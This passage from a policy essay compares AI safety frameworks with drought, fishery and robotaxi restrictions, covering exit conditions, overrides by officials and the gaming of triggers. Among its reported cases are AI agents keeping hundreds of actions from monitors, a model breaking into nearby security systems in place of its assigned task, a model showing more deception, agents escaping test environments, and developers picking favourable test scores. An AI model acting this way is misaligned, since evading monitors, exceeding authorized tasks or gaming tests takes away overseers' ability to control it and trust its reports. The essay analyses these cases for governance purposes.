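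The exit conditions matched the problem, since both concerned the containment that had failed. But neither specified how much red-teaming was enough or what result would count as a pass, and OpenAI judged its own results. In a separate review earlier in the year, the outside AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters reported in late October that the two organizations had not verified the fixes.

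A method from fisheries could make the red-teaming condition more exact. Scientists sometimes estimate a fish population by marking some fish, releasing them, and seeing what share of them turns up in a second catch. Developers could estimate the number of security flaws in the same way. Suppose one team finds 10 flaws in a containment system and a second team, working separately, finds 8, including 4 that the first team also found. The second team found 40 percent of the first team's flaws, so if it found about 40 percent of all flaws, there are about 20. Together the teams found 14, which leaves about 6 undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones. Still, a rule that kept the pause in place until the estimate of undiscovered flaws fell below 1 would be clearer than a promise of additional testing.

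On September 28, while the pause was still on, OpenAI wrote that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If that documentation lists its assumptions, a rule could require work to stop when one of them fails and allow it to restart once the developer has shown that the assumption holds again.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said this was because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters reported on September 28 that The Wall Street Journal had described the model as showing more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

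This restriction concerned the model's tendencies, which suit an exit rule better than abilities do because developers regularly reduce bad tendencies through training. In 56 percent of attempts at one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into nearby security systems instead of solving its assigned task. Astra never did. The results for GPT-6.1 suggest that the next version can also be worse. A tendency can rise and fall like the water in a reservoir, but a developer has to retrain or replace the model to change it.

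OpenAI had some rules before this happened. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block Astra and similar models from internal use. For public releases, a board committee oversees the leadership's decisions on safeguards under OpenAI's 2025 framework. Outsiders had no published pass mark, so they could see that OpenAI had held back a model but not how far the model had fallen short.

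In November, OpenAI released a different model, GPT-6.2 Astra (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026), so nobody had to lift the restriction on GPT-6.1. Replacing a model that has bad tendencies is probably the most natural way to end a restriction. But if a developer trains versions until one passes the tests, it may end up with a model that is good at passing them and still has those tendencies. The replacement should face some tests that the developer did not use while training it.

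### Waymo's freeway rides

On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides in the rest of the country, for the second time in 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The cars continued to carry passengers on city streets.

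Waymo's low crash rate could not have prevented this restriction or justified lifting it, because the published comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. The cars' mistake, entering road closures, may also be dangerous long before it shows up in injury figures. California acted on a few incidents and had no known threshold, such as a number of closures entered per million miles.

Waymo can repair its cars' software and update every car it operates, but showing that the repair works is harder. If the cars pass through 300 typical construction closures without a mistake, Waymo can be about 95 percent confident that they fail in fewer than 1 percent of such closures. Showing a failure rate below 0.1 percent with the same confidence would take about 3,000 closures without a mistake. With a human driver behind the wheel, these trips could be safe enough to make while the ban on driverless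 rides stays in place.

Such trips, like PG&E's line inspections, provide evidence while the restriction is still in place. Testing a hacking model on a closed network with copies of real software could do the same.

The company could also end its pause state by state, because California had imposed only part of the restriction and the company had chosen the rest. Lifting the voluntary part first would give the company more driving data, but it would also expose people in other states to a risk that California had judged too high.

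### When open-weight models catch up

All four restrictions applied to systems that one company operated. A developer that restricts its own model can't stop another developer from training an equally capable one. If the other developer publishes the weights, attackers can use that model without the first company's safeguards.

The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones limits how long a restriction is useful. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that on December 3 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the lag in hacking at six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026).

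A rule on hacking should use the longer estimate, because a model can catch up on general tests and still be worse at attacking software. Raschka's figure also compares open-weight models only with closed models that the public can use. Open-weight models are further behind any stronger model that a company has not released.

If a lag of six to seven months applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have matched its April hacking ability in October or November. The restriction could therefore have given defenders at most six to seven months, counting from the announcement. If defenders repaired 5 percent of the remaining flaws each week, about 51 percent would be left after three months and about 24 percent after six and a half months. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window," a brief period in which AI may give defenders an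 advantage. How much a restriction achieves depends heavily on how many repairs defenders finish before that period ends.

Open-weight models also keep improving. If the lag stayed at seven months, a developer's restriction on a new ability would lose its effect about seven months after the ability first appeared. Restrictions could also lengthen the lag, because some developers train their models partly on the answers of more capable ones, which is harder without access to them.

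### Two reasons to relax

When a restriction stops being worthwhile, officials should find out whether the danger has fallen or the restriction has stopped working. The difference is easy to miss because the cost-loss rule leads to the same result in both cases.

Suppose that misuse would cause losses of 100 a year, and that a restriction costing 10 a year prevents 80 of that. If repairs later reduce the possible losses to 10, the restriction can prevent only 8, which is less than it costs, so officials should lift it. Suppose instead that the repairs never happen and someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model. The possible losses rise to 150, and because most attackers would switch models, the restriction again prevents only 8. Officials should lift it here too, but society then faces losses of 150 a year instead of 10.

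Officials may end a restriction because the danger has fallen or because attackers have found another model with the same ability. If the danger has fallen, officials can also scale back the emergency measures that accompanied the restriction. If attackers have found another model, officials need more of those measures, such as faster repairs, wider access for defenders and better monitoring of attacks. The announcement that a restriction has ended should state which reason applies. Otherwise people may think an ability has become safe when officials have only lost control of it.

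The second reason covers OpenAI's provision for adjusting its safeguards when a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, and Anthropic's promise to delay a model only while it has a significant lead. Such provisions are reasonable in principle, since a restriction that prevents nothing still burdens legitimate users. But they are tempting to misuse, because a company that wants to release a model can nearly always point to a competitor. If two companies could each relax their safeguards to slightly below the other's, they could end up with almost none. OpenAI tries to prevent this by requiring itself to stay more protective than the rival.

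A company that wants to relax a restriction because it has become useless should have to show that an open-weight model with its safeguards removed has the same dangerous ability on the same tests. It should also have to show that attackers can run that model, which may take expensive hardware if the model is large. The company should then relax only the restriction on that ability. For example, an open-weight model that is good at hacking doesn't justify weakening the filters on questions about pathogens.

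Some attackers won't switch even after the open-weight model has caught up. Many are careless or unskilled and use whatever is easiest, and a popular chatbot is easier than a model they have to set up themselves. A light safeguard can therefore still be worth keeping, but a highly restrictive one, such as withholding the whole model, probably isn't.

### Why releasing weights has no exit rule

Every restriction described so far can be tightened again after someone eases it. Anthropic can send more of Fable 5's questions to the older model, OpenAI can stop another training run, and Waymo can take its cars off the freeway. But a developer can't withdraw a model's weights after publishing them. When OpenAI delayed an open-weight model in 2025 for more safety tests, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," Samaa TV reported.

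The developer also can't add a filter to copies running on other people's computers, block an account, or see how anyone uses the model. It can publish a safer version, but people who want the dangerous one will keep it. Only better defenses in the rest of the world can still reduce the risk. An exit rule is therefore impossible, and all the caution has to go into deciding whether to release the model.

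The effect on that decision can be large. Suppose a model would bring benefits of 3 a month for two years but, if dangerous, would also cause losses of 100 a month while people can use it. A developer that runs the model on its own servers would notice the harm and withdraw the model after two months. A developer that publishes the weights could not withdraw it, so the losses would continue for the full two years.

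| | If the model is safe | If the model is dangerous | Release is worthwhile if the chance of danger is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the developer's servers | gain of 72 | loss of 194 | 27% |
| With published weights | gain of 72 | loss of 2,328 | 3% |

In this example, the developer can accept a 3 percent chance that the model is unsafe if it publishes the weights, about a ninth of the 27 percent it can accept if it hosts the model. Publishing the weights also lets researchers study the model directly, and lets hospitals and companies run it without sending private data to anyone. If this doubled the benefits, the limit for publishing would rise to 6 percent, still far below 27. The gap would be much smaller if the harm came in one attack during the first month, since the hosted model would then cause it too.

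A developer could start with a release it can undo. It could offer the model on its own servers for several months, watch how people misuse it, and have outsiders remove the safeguards from a copy and test it. If the results are good, it could then publish the weights. This delays the benefits of publishing them, and a trial without incident would not rule out a rare catastrophe. But the developer could still withdraw the model during the trial, which it can't do once the weights are public.

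## When officials overrule the trigger

Restrictions take effect only when someone acts on the trigger, and most rules let officials overrule it. Officials have done so to correct for poor indicators and to respond to events nobody had planned for, but also to delay limits that voters or an industry disliked.

### How much freedom the rules leave

Southwest Florida's water district must compare rainfall, streamflow and groundwater with past records at least once a month, and it combines the results into four drought levels. A single rainfall or streamflow reading in the lowest 5 percent is enough for the top level. But the district doesn't have to restrict water use at any level. The Florida Administrative Code's *Evaluating Water Conditions* defines the indicators and levels as "decision-making tools, not values that will automatically trigger a District response."

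The South Carolina Code of Regulations' *Drought Alert Phases* lets officials declare a drought phase if any index points to it, but does not require them to act on one index alone. They also check other evidence, such as water demand and the condition of farms and forests. Under the Edwards Aquifer's rule, by contrast, one low reading is enough to trigger pumping cuts. South Carolina's approach protects against a faulty index, but it also lets officials keep waiting for more evidence, which the Edwards rule guards against.

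Corpus Christi's drought plan sets exact storage levels for each stage, but it also lets the city manager start or end any stage "at any time" he thinks it necessary. He must notify the city council first.

AI companies' safety frameworks are closest to the Florida rule. Senior staff can make a decision that departs from the test scores without a formal override, and at OpenAI the board can reverse that decision.

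### Mackerel quotas above the scientific advice

Fishing has a long public record of overrides because scientists publish catch advice every year and anyone can compare it with the actual catch. Mackerel catches in the north-east Atlantic have exceeded the advice in every year but one since 1998, according to WeAreAquaculture's *North East Atlantic mackerel stock at lowest level in 20 years*. ICES (2025) put the average excess since 2010 at 39 percent.

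The European Union, Britain, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands, Greenland and Russia all have an interest in the same stock, and they set their own quotas when they can't agree on shares. For 2026, ICES advised catching no more than 174,357 tonnes in total, 77 percent below the estimated catch for 2025. In the UK government's *Agreed record of fisheries consultations*, Britain, Norway, Iceland and the Faroes "noted" this advice and agreed on a total of 299,010 tonnes.

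The four parties claimed 79.45 percent of that total, or about 237,600 tonnes, so their quotas alone exceeded the advice for the whole stock by 36 percent. Russia set itself a quota of another 67,548 tonnes, according to SeafoodSource's *North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission continues steps to address Russian mackerel fishing* (2026). That brought the combined quotas to 75 percent above the advice, not counting the EU's. The EU based its provisional quota for the first half of the year on a total of 156,921 tonnes, 90 percent of the advice, World Fishing reported.

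The fleets were on course to catch about 400,000 tonnes of mackerel in 2026, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026). That is 2.3 times what scientists advised but 47 percent less than the year before, so governments did respond to the advice, but only partly.

In September 2026, ICES doubled its mackerel catch advice for 2027 to just under 352,000 tonnes because the spawning stock was now above the precautionary limit (Jonassen, 2026, *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles*). The stock would probably be larger if the fleets had caught less, so the increase doesn't show that the excess catch was harmless. According to the Blue Marine Foundation, a conservation group, the stock has shrunk by 72 percent since 2016. The new advice is 11 percent below the expected 2026 catch, so following it would require another cut.

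The incentives explain much of the record. A country with a 12 percent share of the stock that catches an extra 10,000 tonnes keeps all of that catch but bears only about 12 percent of the resulting loss to future catches. Each country can make the same calculation, and ICES can only advise them.

Ministers can also set stricter limits than scientists recommend. In October 2026, EU ministers raised the 2027 limit for central Baltic herring by 71 percent but kept it below the recommended level, according to The Brussels Times' *EU raises crucial Baltic fishing quotas but keeps cod limits strict* (2026). They also kept a three-month closure during the spawning season.

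### How Canada reopened the northern cod fishery

Officials can change a trigger's result without changing its wording if they change the reference level behind it. Canada did this before it reopened the northern cod fishery, which had collapsed by 1992. Its fisheries department places a stock that falls below its reference level in a "critical" zone, where catches should be as low as possible. For northern cod, that level came from the stock's average size in the 1980s. In 2023, the department adopted a new assessment that used data going back to 1954 and produced a much lower reference level. This moved the cod into the less restrictive "cautious" zone, and by the new measure they had been there since 2016.

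The stock changed zones because of the new reference level, not a sudden increase in fish. For example, a hypothetical stock of 400,000 tonnes is half of a reference level of 800,000 tonnes but 25 percent above one of 320,000 tonnes.

In June 2024, the fisheries minister ended the moratorium and set a catch limit of 18,000 tonnes, up from about 13,000 tonnes for a restricted inshore fishery the year before. Department officials had recommended keeping the moratorium, according to internal documents that The Canadian Press later reported. The government raised the limit again in 2025, to 38,000 tonnes.

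The scientists had a good reason to revise the level, since a longer record is usually a better guide to how many fish the sea can support. The minister's decision was separate, because a stock in the cautious zone doesn't have to be fished commercially. An agency can help the public distinguish the revision from the decision by reporting the stock's condition under both the old and new levels for a few years. AI developers could do the same when they replace a test or redefine a threshold.

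### An emergency that kept moving

Corpus Christi has a Level 1 Water Emergency above its three compulsory drought stages. It begins when the city manager determines that supply will fall short of demand within 180 days, and it can end when he determines that the shortfall is more than 180 days away. The trigger is therefore a forecast, and the same 180-day threshold applies to entering and leaving the emergency.

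In 2026 the forecast changed almost every month.

| When officials gave the projection | Projected start of the emergency | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|
| March | As early as May 2026, or never | Five different scenarios |
| April | September 2026 | New wells produced less than planned |
| May | December 2026 | Rain, more wells, a fuller Lake Texana |
| June 23 | September 2027 | Rain and groundwater |
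| July 27 | September 2028 | July floods |

The April date came from a draft presentation that KRIS 6 News obtained. The city had 14 wells that could pump 21 million gallons a day, but state limits on salt in the river held them to about 14 million. KEDT's *Corpus Christi delays water emergency declaration to December* (2026) reported the next change. Lee (2026) reported the one after that in *Corpus Christi gets reprieve from drought emergency*, and KEDT's *Corpus Christi delays water emergency declaration to 2028* (2026) reported the last. In about three months, the projected date of the emergency had been pushed two years later.

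When supply and demand are nearly equal, a forecast like this is very sensitive to small changes in either, while a trigger based on storage alone would barely move. Suppose a city has 60 units of water in storage, uses 10 a month and receives 8. Storage falls by 2 a month and runs out in 30 months, so a six-month trigger is 24 months away. If the city receives only 6 a month, storage runs out in 15 months and the trigger is 9 months away. If it receives 9, the trigger is 54 months away.

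The forecast still had an advantage over the storage level because it counted wells and other sources outside the two main reservoirs. But it also depended on assumptions about future rain and about wells that were not yet working. The manager may delay the emergency if other sources can fully meet demand, and those sources could include plants the city has not built yet.

### Votes postponed and rules waived

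While the date moved, the council was deciding what an emergency would require. On April 28, with the reservoirs at 8 percent, it unanimously postponed a vote on cutting everyone's use by 25 percent because members wanted to know how the city would enforce the cuts. On May 12 it gave the plan initial approval, 7 to 2, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It then postponed the final vote, partly over whether apartments should count as homes or businesses.

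In early June, the Corpus Christi city council gave final approval to a household allocation of 6,000 gallons a month, up from the 5,250 the water department had recommended in April (City of Corpus Christi, *City Council Gives Final Approval of Level 1 Water Emergency Policies*, 2026). The council also authorized the manager to start surcharges as soon as he declares an emergency.

The delays did no visible harm because it rained, but nobody could have counted on that in April. If the earliest March scenario had come true, the emergency would have begun in May, before the city had final limits or penalties. The council never overruled the trigger, but it hadn't decided what the trigger would do, which could have had much the same effect.

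The state did overrule other triggers. In March, Governor Greg Abbott criticized the city's "lack of ability to make a decision" and threatened to intervene, the Texas Tribune (2026) reported. He asked state agencies to speed up water permits and urged the river authority that runs Lake Texana to change its drought plan. The authority would probably have cut the city's supply when the lake fell to 50 percent. Instead, the authority decided not to cut it and to reconsider at 40 percent, according to the City of Corpus Christi's *Lake Texana Curtailment Postponed, City Secures Bed and Banks Permit*.

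The city also got a permit to send groundwater down the Nueces River to its treatment plant. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality issued it without public notice or any right to a contested hearing, because the governor had suspended those requirements. Together, the two measures were to provide another 8 million gallons a day by the end of May, compared with the roughly 14 million that the city's residents use.

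These waivers made the emergency less likely by increasing supply, which is a better reason to postpone a restriction than unpopularity. They also shifted some of the risk to other people. Lake Texana's managers gave up a protection for everyone who relies on the lake, and people living near the wells lost their chance to object before pumping began. The lake then rose by more than 20 percentage points in about a month, so the decision on its water turned out well. If the drought had continued, the authority might have needed deeper cuts later.

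### The exemption that industry bought

Corpus Christi had also weakened its emergency response years in advance. Since October 2018, large industrial customers have been able to buy an exemption from drought surcharges by paying an extra 31 cents per 1,000 gallons, whether or not there is a drought. The fee raises about $6 million a year, which the city reserves for new water supplies. KRIS 6 News counted about ten exempt companies and the Texas Tribune eight, including the oil refiners Valero, Citgo and Flint Hills. Roughly 20 large industrial customers use up to 60 percent of the city's water.

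City officials deny that companies can pay to avoid the restrictions. The City of Corpus Christi's *City Statement* says that companies paying the fee must still obey all restrictions and curtailment rules in Stages 1 to 3, and that the fee replaces a surcharge in a Level 1 emergency. This is hard to reconcile with the drought plan, which exempts the same companies from "City curtailment of water" in those stages unless state law requires it. The exemption may cover only cuts to a company's total supply, not rules on uses such as watering lawns, but the statement says the companies must obey curtailment rules too.

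In an emergency, the exempt companies would have to cut their water use like everyone else, but they would not face the main penalty for failing to do so. Suppose a refinery that normally uses 100 million gallons a month has to cut to 75 million. If it ignored the limit, it would owe a surcharge of $100,000 a month under the June rates. An exempt refinery would owe only the $31,000 fee it pays even when there is no drought, so the fee gives it no extra reason to save water during one.

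City officials later pointed to a state law that would let them cut off an exempt company for failing to comply. But Zanoni had said the city had no plans to shut off industrial customers because of safety concerns, and the April draft reserved meter cutoffs for a more severe emergency. One council member asked whether the council had been "misinformed or misled" about the exemption applying in an emergency, according to KRIS 6 News' *Running Dry*. The council can't repeal the program quickly either, because it must give the companies at least five years' notice.

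An AI regulator could create a similar problem by letting companies buy exemptions from future restrictions. Even if the money went to safety research, the restrictions would be weakest for the largest developers, where they would matter most.

### How AI companies have revised their frameworks

Unlike a fishing fleet, an AI company can rewrite the rule that restricts it. AI companies have made their frameworks stricter in some ways and looser in others.

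| Company and period | Earlier commitment | Later commitment | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 to 2026 | Pause if protections are not ready for the next level | Delay in narrower circumstances, mainly when it has a significant lead | Weaker |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | ASL-3 security covers a wider range of insiders | Sophisticated insiders excluded | Weaker |
| OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 | Persuasion is one of four tracked risks | Persuasion no longer tracked | Weaker |
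| OpenAI, 2025 to late 2026 | Safeguards tied mainly to capability thresholds | Also safety cases, and a review before a model moves from research to staff use to release | Stronger |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 to 2026 | No threshold for harmful manipulation | Thresholds for manipulation and for lesser risks | Stronger |
| xAI, 2025 to 2026 | Numerical limits on harmful answers and dishonesty | Overall judgment of the risk | Weaker |

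The stronger commitments mostly add risks to watch and reviews to complete, while several of the weaker ones concern when a company has to stop. A review takes some staff time, but a company that pauses can lose its position in the market.

Some revisions were reasonable. xAI had reason to drop its dishonesty limit, but it didn't replace it with a new number. The timing of a change also matters. Anthropic narrowed its security standard about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to need that standard. Even if the narrower standard was sensible, people have good reason to doubt a company's claim to meet a standard that it changed just before it had to meet it.

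Clauses about competitors have grown the most. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. Under the 2024 version, it could do so if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk. By 2026, the company had separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. OpenAI added its clause on rivals in April 2025. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

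Like a mackerel fleet, the companies argue that restraint by one does little good if the others take what it leaves. This is partly correct, but the mackerel record shows what can happen when everyone acts on it. The AI case is somewhat easier, because not every attacker will switch to a competitor's model.

### Who could restrict a model by law

A company can waive its own framework, but not a law. In the European Union, the European Commission can restrict general-purpose models. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. The Commission can overrule this trigger in either direction, by accepting a developer's argument that its model is an exception or by designating a model below that figure.

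Passing the figure brings extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents, but no ban. Before the Commission can restrict a model over a systemic risk, it must evaluate the model and find a serious and substantiated concern. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

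Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after their AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission's power begins too late to address dangers that arise before release.

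The United States had no equivalent law in early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals in Congress, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What it would add | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Not law |
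| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, and power to require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |

The MONITOR Act would change what happens when the government does nothing. A model that needs approval stays off the market until the regulator decides. If the government instead has to act to block a model, the developer can release it while officials are still studying it. Requiring approval is therefore safer when a release can't be undone, but slow decisions then keep harmless models off the market too.

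Anthropic circulated a draft bill under which the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). A court would be a strong check on officials who overreact, but evidence that a catastrophe is imminent may arrive too late to prevent it.

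### When discretion helps

The best argument for discretion is that indicators can be wrong. Australian fire officials would usually have underestimated the danger in shrubland if they had strictly followed the old forest index. An official with good local knowledge can notice such errors before anyone corrects the formula.

Discretion also lets decision-makers respond to events that a rule's designers left out. Anthropic and OpenAI both went further than their written rules required. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview although its main policy had no hacking threshold, and OpenAI paused all its frontier training although its existing rule covered only single runs.

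But overriding a rule helps only if officials can tell when the rule is wrong. Suppose a trigger is wrong in 20 of 100 cases and officials overrule it in 15. If the trigger was wrong in 10 of those 15, the officials correct 10 errors and add 5, leaving 15. If it was wrong in only 5, they correct 5 and add 10, leaving 25. When all errors are equally harmful, officials have to be right in more than half of their overrides to do better than the trigger.

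When officials' overrides all go the same way, it is a sign that they are doing something other than correcting errors. Scientific estimates of a fish stock can be too high or too low, so governments that were only correcting them would sometimes have caught less than the advice allowed. For mackerel, they have caught more in nearly every year since 1998. The AI record is too short for this test. It includes the two strict decisions above, but also xAI's release of a model with a dishonesty rate well over the company's own limit.

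Discretion can also make a rule less useful before officials overrule anything. If companies expect officials to give in to pressure, they have less reason to prepare for restrictions and more reason to lobby. In Corpus Christi, the problem was uncertainty. Bob Paulison, head of the local industry association, said that after more than a year of talks, companies still didn't know when an emergency would begin, how much water they would get or how the city would enforce the limits.

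### Making overrides harder to abuse

The simplest remedy is to make officials publish their reasons. Texas regulators published theirs in August 2026, when they suspended the required releases of reservoir water to the bays near Corpus Christi. They wrote that a return to critical storage levels was foreseeable, and that nobody had found fish kills directly attributable to the missing water. On the same day, the city eased its limits on lawn watering.

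Because the reasons were public, critics could answer them. In the Texas Observer's *Corpus Christi Withholds Water to Wetlands While Lifting Restrictions on Lawns*, Kirsten Stansell, who heads the local estuary program, said Nueces Bay had become saltier than the Gulf of Mexico since the releases stopped in 2024. Larry McKinney, a former state wildlife official, said "the city has chosen lawns over the bay." Publishing reasons helps people judge an override but doesn't necessarily stop it, and these objections didn't change the decision.

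California has a similar requirement for AI. Its 2025 law requires large developers that materially change their safety frameworks to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law would be more useful if developers also had to publish their current models' results under both versions, as Canada could have done for cod.

A time limit makes officials defend an override again. The Texas order had a time limit. The agency's executive director issued the order without a hearing, but three commissioners had to review it within weeks, before it expired. They affirmed it, according to the City of Corpus Christi's *TCEQ Commissioners Affirm Emergency Order Suspending Pass-Through Releases into Bays and Estuaries* (2026). This is a good arrangement for an emergency because one official can act quickly and others check the decision soon afterward.

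Still, a temporary override can become permanent if the rule is rewritten before the override ends. KRIS 6 News (2026) reported that by June the three holders of the reservoir rights had agreed to seek an increase in the release trigger from 30 to 50 percent of storage. A state representative has pledged to repeal the requirement altogether. An AI company could likewise waive a safeguard for 60 days and use that time to rewrite its framework. To prevent this, the rule could bar loosening a restriction while it is being overridden.

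If officials expect to need the same exception repeatedly, they can write it into the rule and test it first. In 2026, five of the mackerel parties asked ICES to simulate rules that would allow limited fishing even when the stock was below safe limits. ICES's *Technical service regarding the impacts of different rebuilding Harvest Control Rules* (2026) records their stated aim of balancing recovery against the effects on livelihoods. They asked for a quick version of closed-loop simulation because time was short. Testing an exception in advance is much better than exceeding the advice without a plan, provided the governments then follow the rule they choose.

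The strongest remedy is to give the decision to someone who doesn't profit from the override. Since 2006, US federal law has barred regional fishery councils, whose members often come from the industry, from setting catch limits above the level their scientific advisers recommend, though they can set lower ones. For 2023, NOAA, the federal agency in charge of fisheries, reported that 94 percent of the stocks it could assess were free of overfishing. The governments that share the mackerel stock have no such ceiling and have exceeded scientific advice for decades. The comparison isn't a clean test, because most US stocks don't have several rival countries fishing them. A ceiling also doesn't help if the scientists overestimate the stock.

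AI companies have outside reviewers, but in the United States no outside body sets that kind of ceiling for them. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff members access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. The reviewers can therefore tell the public if the company overrules its own framework, but they can't stop it from doing so.

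A regulator could adopt the US fisheries rule by setting minimum safeguards for each test result and letting developers use stronger ones. A developer that thought a result was a false alarm could ask for an exception, with published reasons and an expiry date. If the regulator let the exception lapse, a hosted model's safeguards would return. An expiry date would have no effect on published weights, so the regulator would have to approve the exception before their release.

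## How triggers are gamed

Anyone who knows the rule can see when officials overrule a trigger. Gaming is harder to notice because the rule stays in force while someone changes the measurement it depends on. The people with the most to lose from a restriction often supply that measurement. Skippers fill in logbooks that affect their own catch limits, and AI companies run most of the tests that determine whether they can release a model.

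### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it to control something. People now usually quote a later version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A trigger creates an incentive to change the indicator without changing the danger, because that may be the easiest way to avoid a restriction.

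A developer can raise its model's safety score without cheating and without making the model any safer. Suppose it trains 20 versions of a model that are all equally safe, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. If it releases the version with the best score, that score will be about 3.7 points above the average.

The more easily people can change an indicator without changing the danger, the more gaming distorts it. A reservoir level is fairly robust, since the simplest way for a city to keep it up is to use less water. A test score is much easier to change while the danger stays the same.

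### False and selective reporting

Carlos Rafael, who owned one of the largest fishing fleets in the northeastern United States, pleaded guilty in 2017 to misreporting about 783,000 pounds of fish (355 tonnes) over roughly four years. He told regulators that his boats' catches of cod, sole and other fish with strict limits were haddock or other plentiful species. A judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison.

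Regulators could normally compare a boat's report with the report of the dealer who bought the fish. Rafael owned both the boats and the dealer, so his false records matched. He was caught largely because he described the scheme to undercover tax agents posing as buyers for his business.

An AI developer can mislead people by choosing which real results to publish. In 2025, outside researchers identified 27 model versions that Meta had privately tested on a popular chatbot leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. Meta wanted to look capable, but a developer trying to stay below a danger threshold could publish its lowest score instead.

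A developer can also publish safety results late or not at all. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, which usually contains those results, although it had promised governments that it would report them. Google said it had tested the model before release. Fortune also reported that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 that spring, on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model." OpenAI's reasoning models beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks, but the company advertised it as more capable than the earlier GPT-4o. If a developer can decide which models a rule covers, it can avoid the rule without falsifying a score.

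Some errors are probably accidents. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and found that the company had counted one missing survey answer as a "no." METR did not suggest that this was deliberate. But an outsider who sees only the summary can't tell an accident from a deliberate error. A rule should therefore require developers to publish the number of missing answers, failed runs and discarded tests along with the final result.

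### Just under the line

A fixed trigger gives people a reason to land slightly below it. Economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found a clear case in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants hired private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. When the researchers had the same plants measured again, true emissions were usually higher.

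Computing-power thresholds in AI law could encourage developers to behave the same way. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 calculations and California's is 10^26. A developer planning a training run of 1.1 × 10^25 could stay under the EU threshold by shortening the run slightly or by training a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. It could also have the model use more computing power on each answer after training, which may not count toward the total.

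There is no well-documented case of a developer designing a model around one of these lines. The best statistical sign would be bunching, with many models just below the threshold and few just above it, as in Gujarat. Outsiders can't check for this reliably, because companies often keep their training totals secret. Bunching would also not prove intent. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10^25 calculations to train this year would take about 3.3 × 10^24 next year, and would fall below the line without any attempt to avoid it. The leading developers also have little to gain from staying under the European line, since their best models need far more computing than that, and the Commission can designate a model below the line anyway.

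The closest real case is Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which partly depends on whether progress has doubled in speed. In a public report in August 2026, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. Its central estimate of the speedup was just under 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

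METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

This shows how much can depend on a difference too small to measure, though it doesn't show that Anthropic adjusted the estimate to stay under 2. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's own later estimate from benchmark scores as 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Estimates of 1.97 and 2.03 are practically the same result. A rule could remove most of the temptation to adjust the estimate by taking effect when the upper end of the interval passes the trigger. The developer would then gain by measuring more precisely, because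 a narrower interval could keep the upper end below the trigger without manipulation.

### Shifting the baseline

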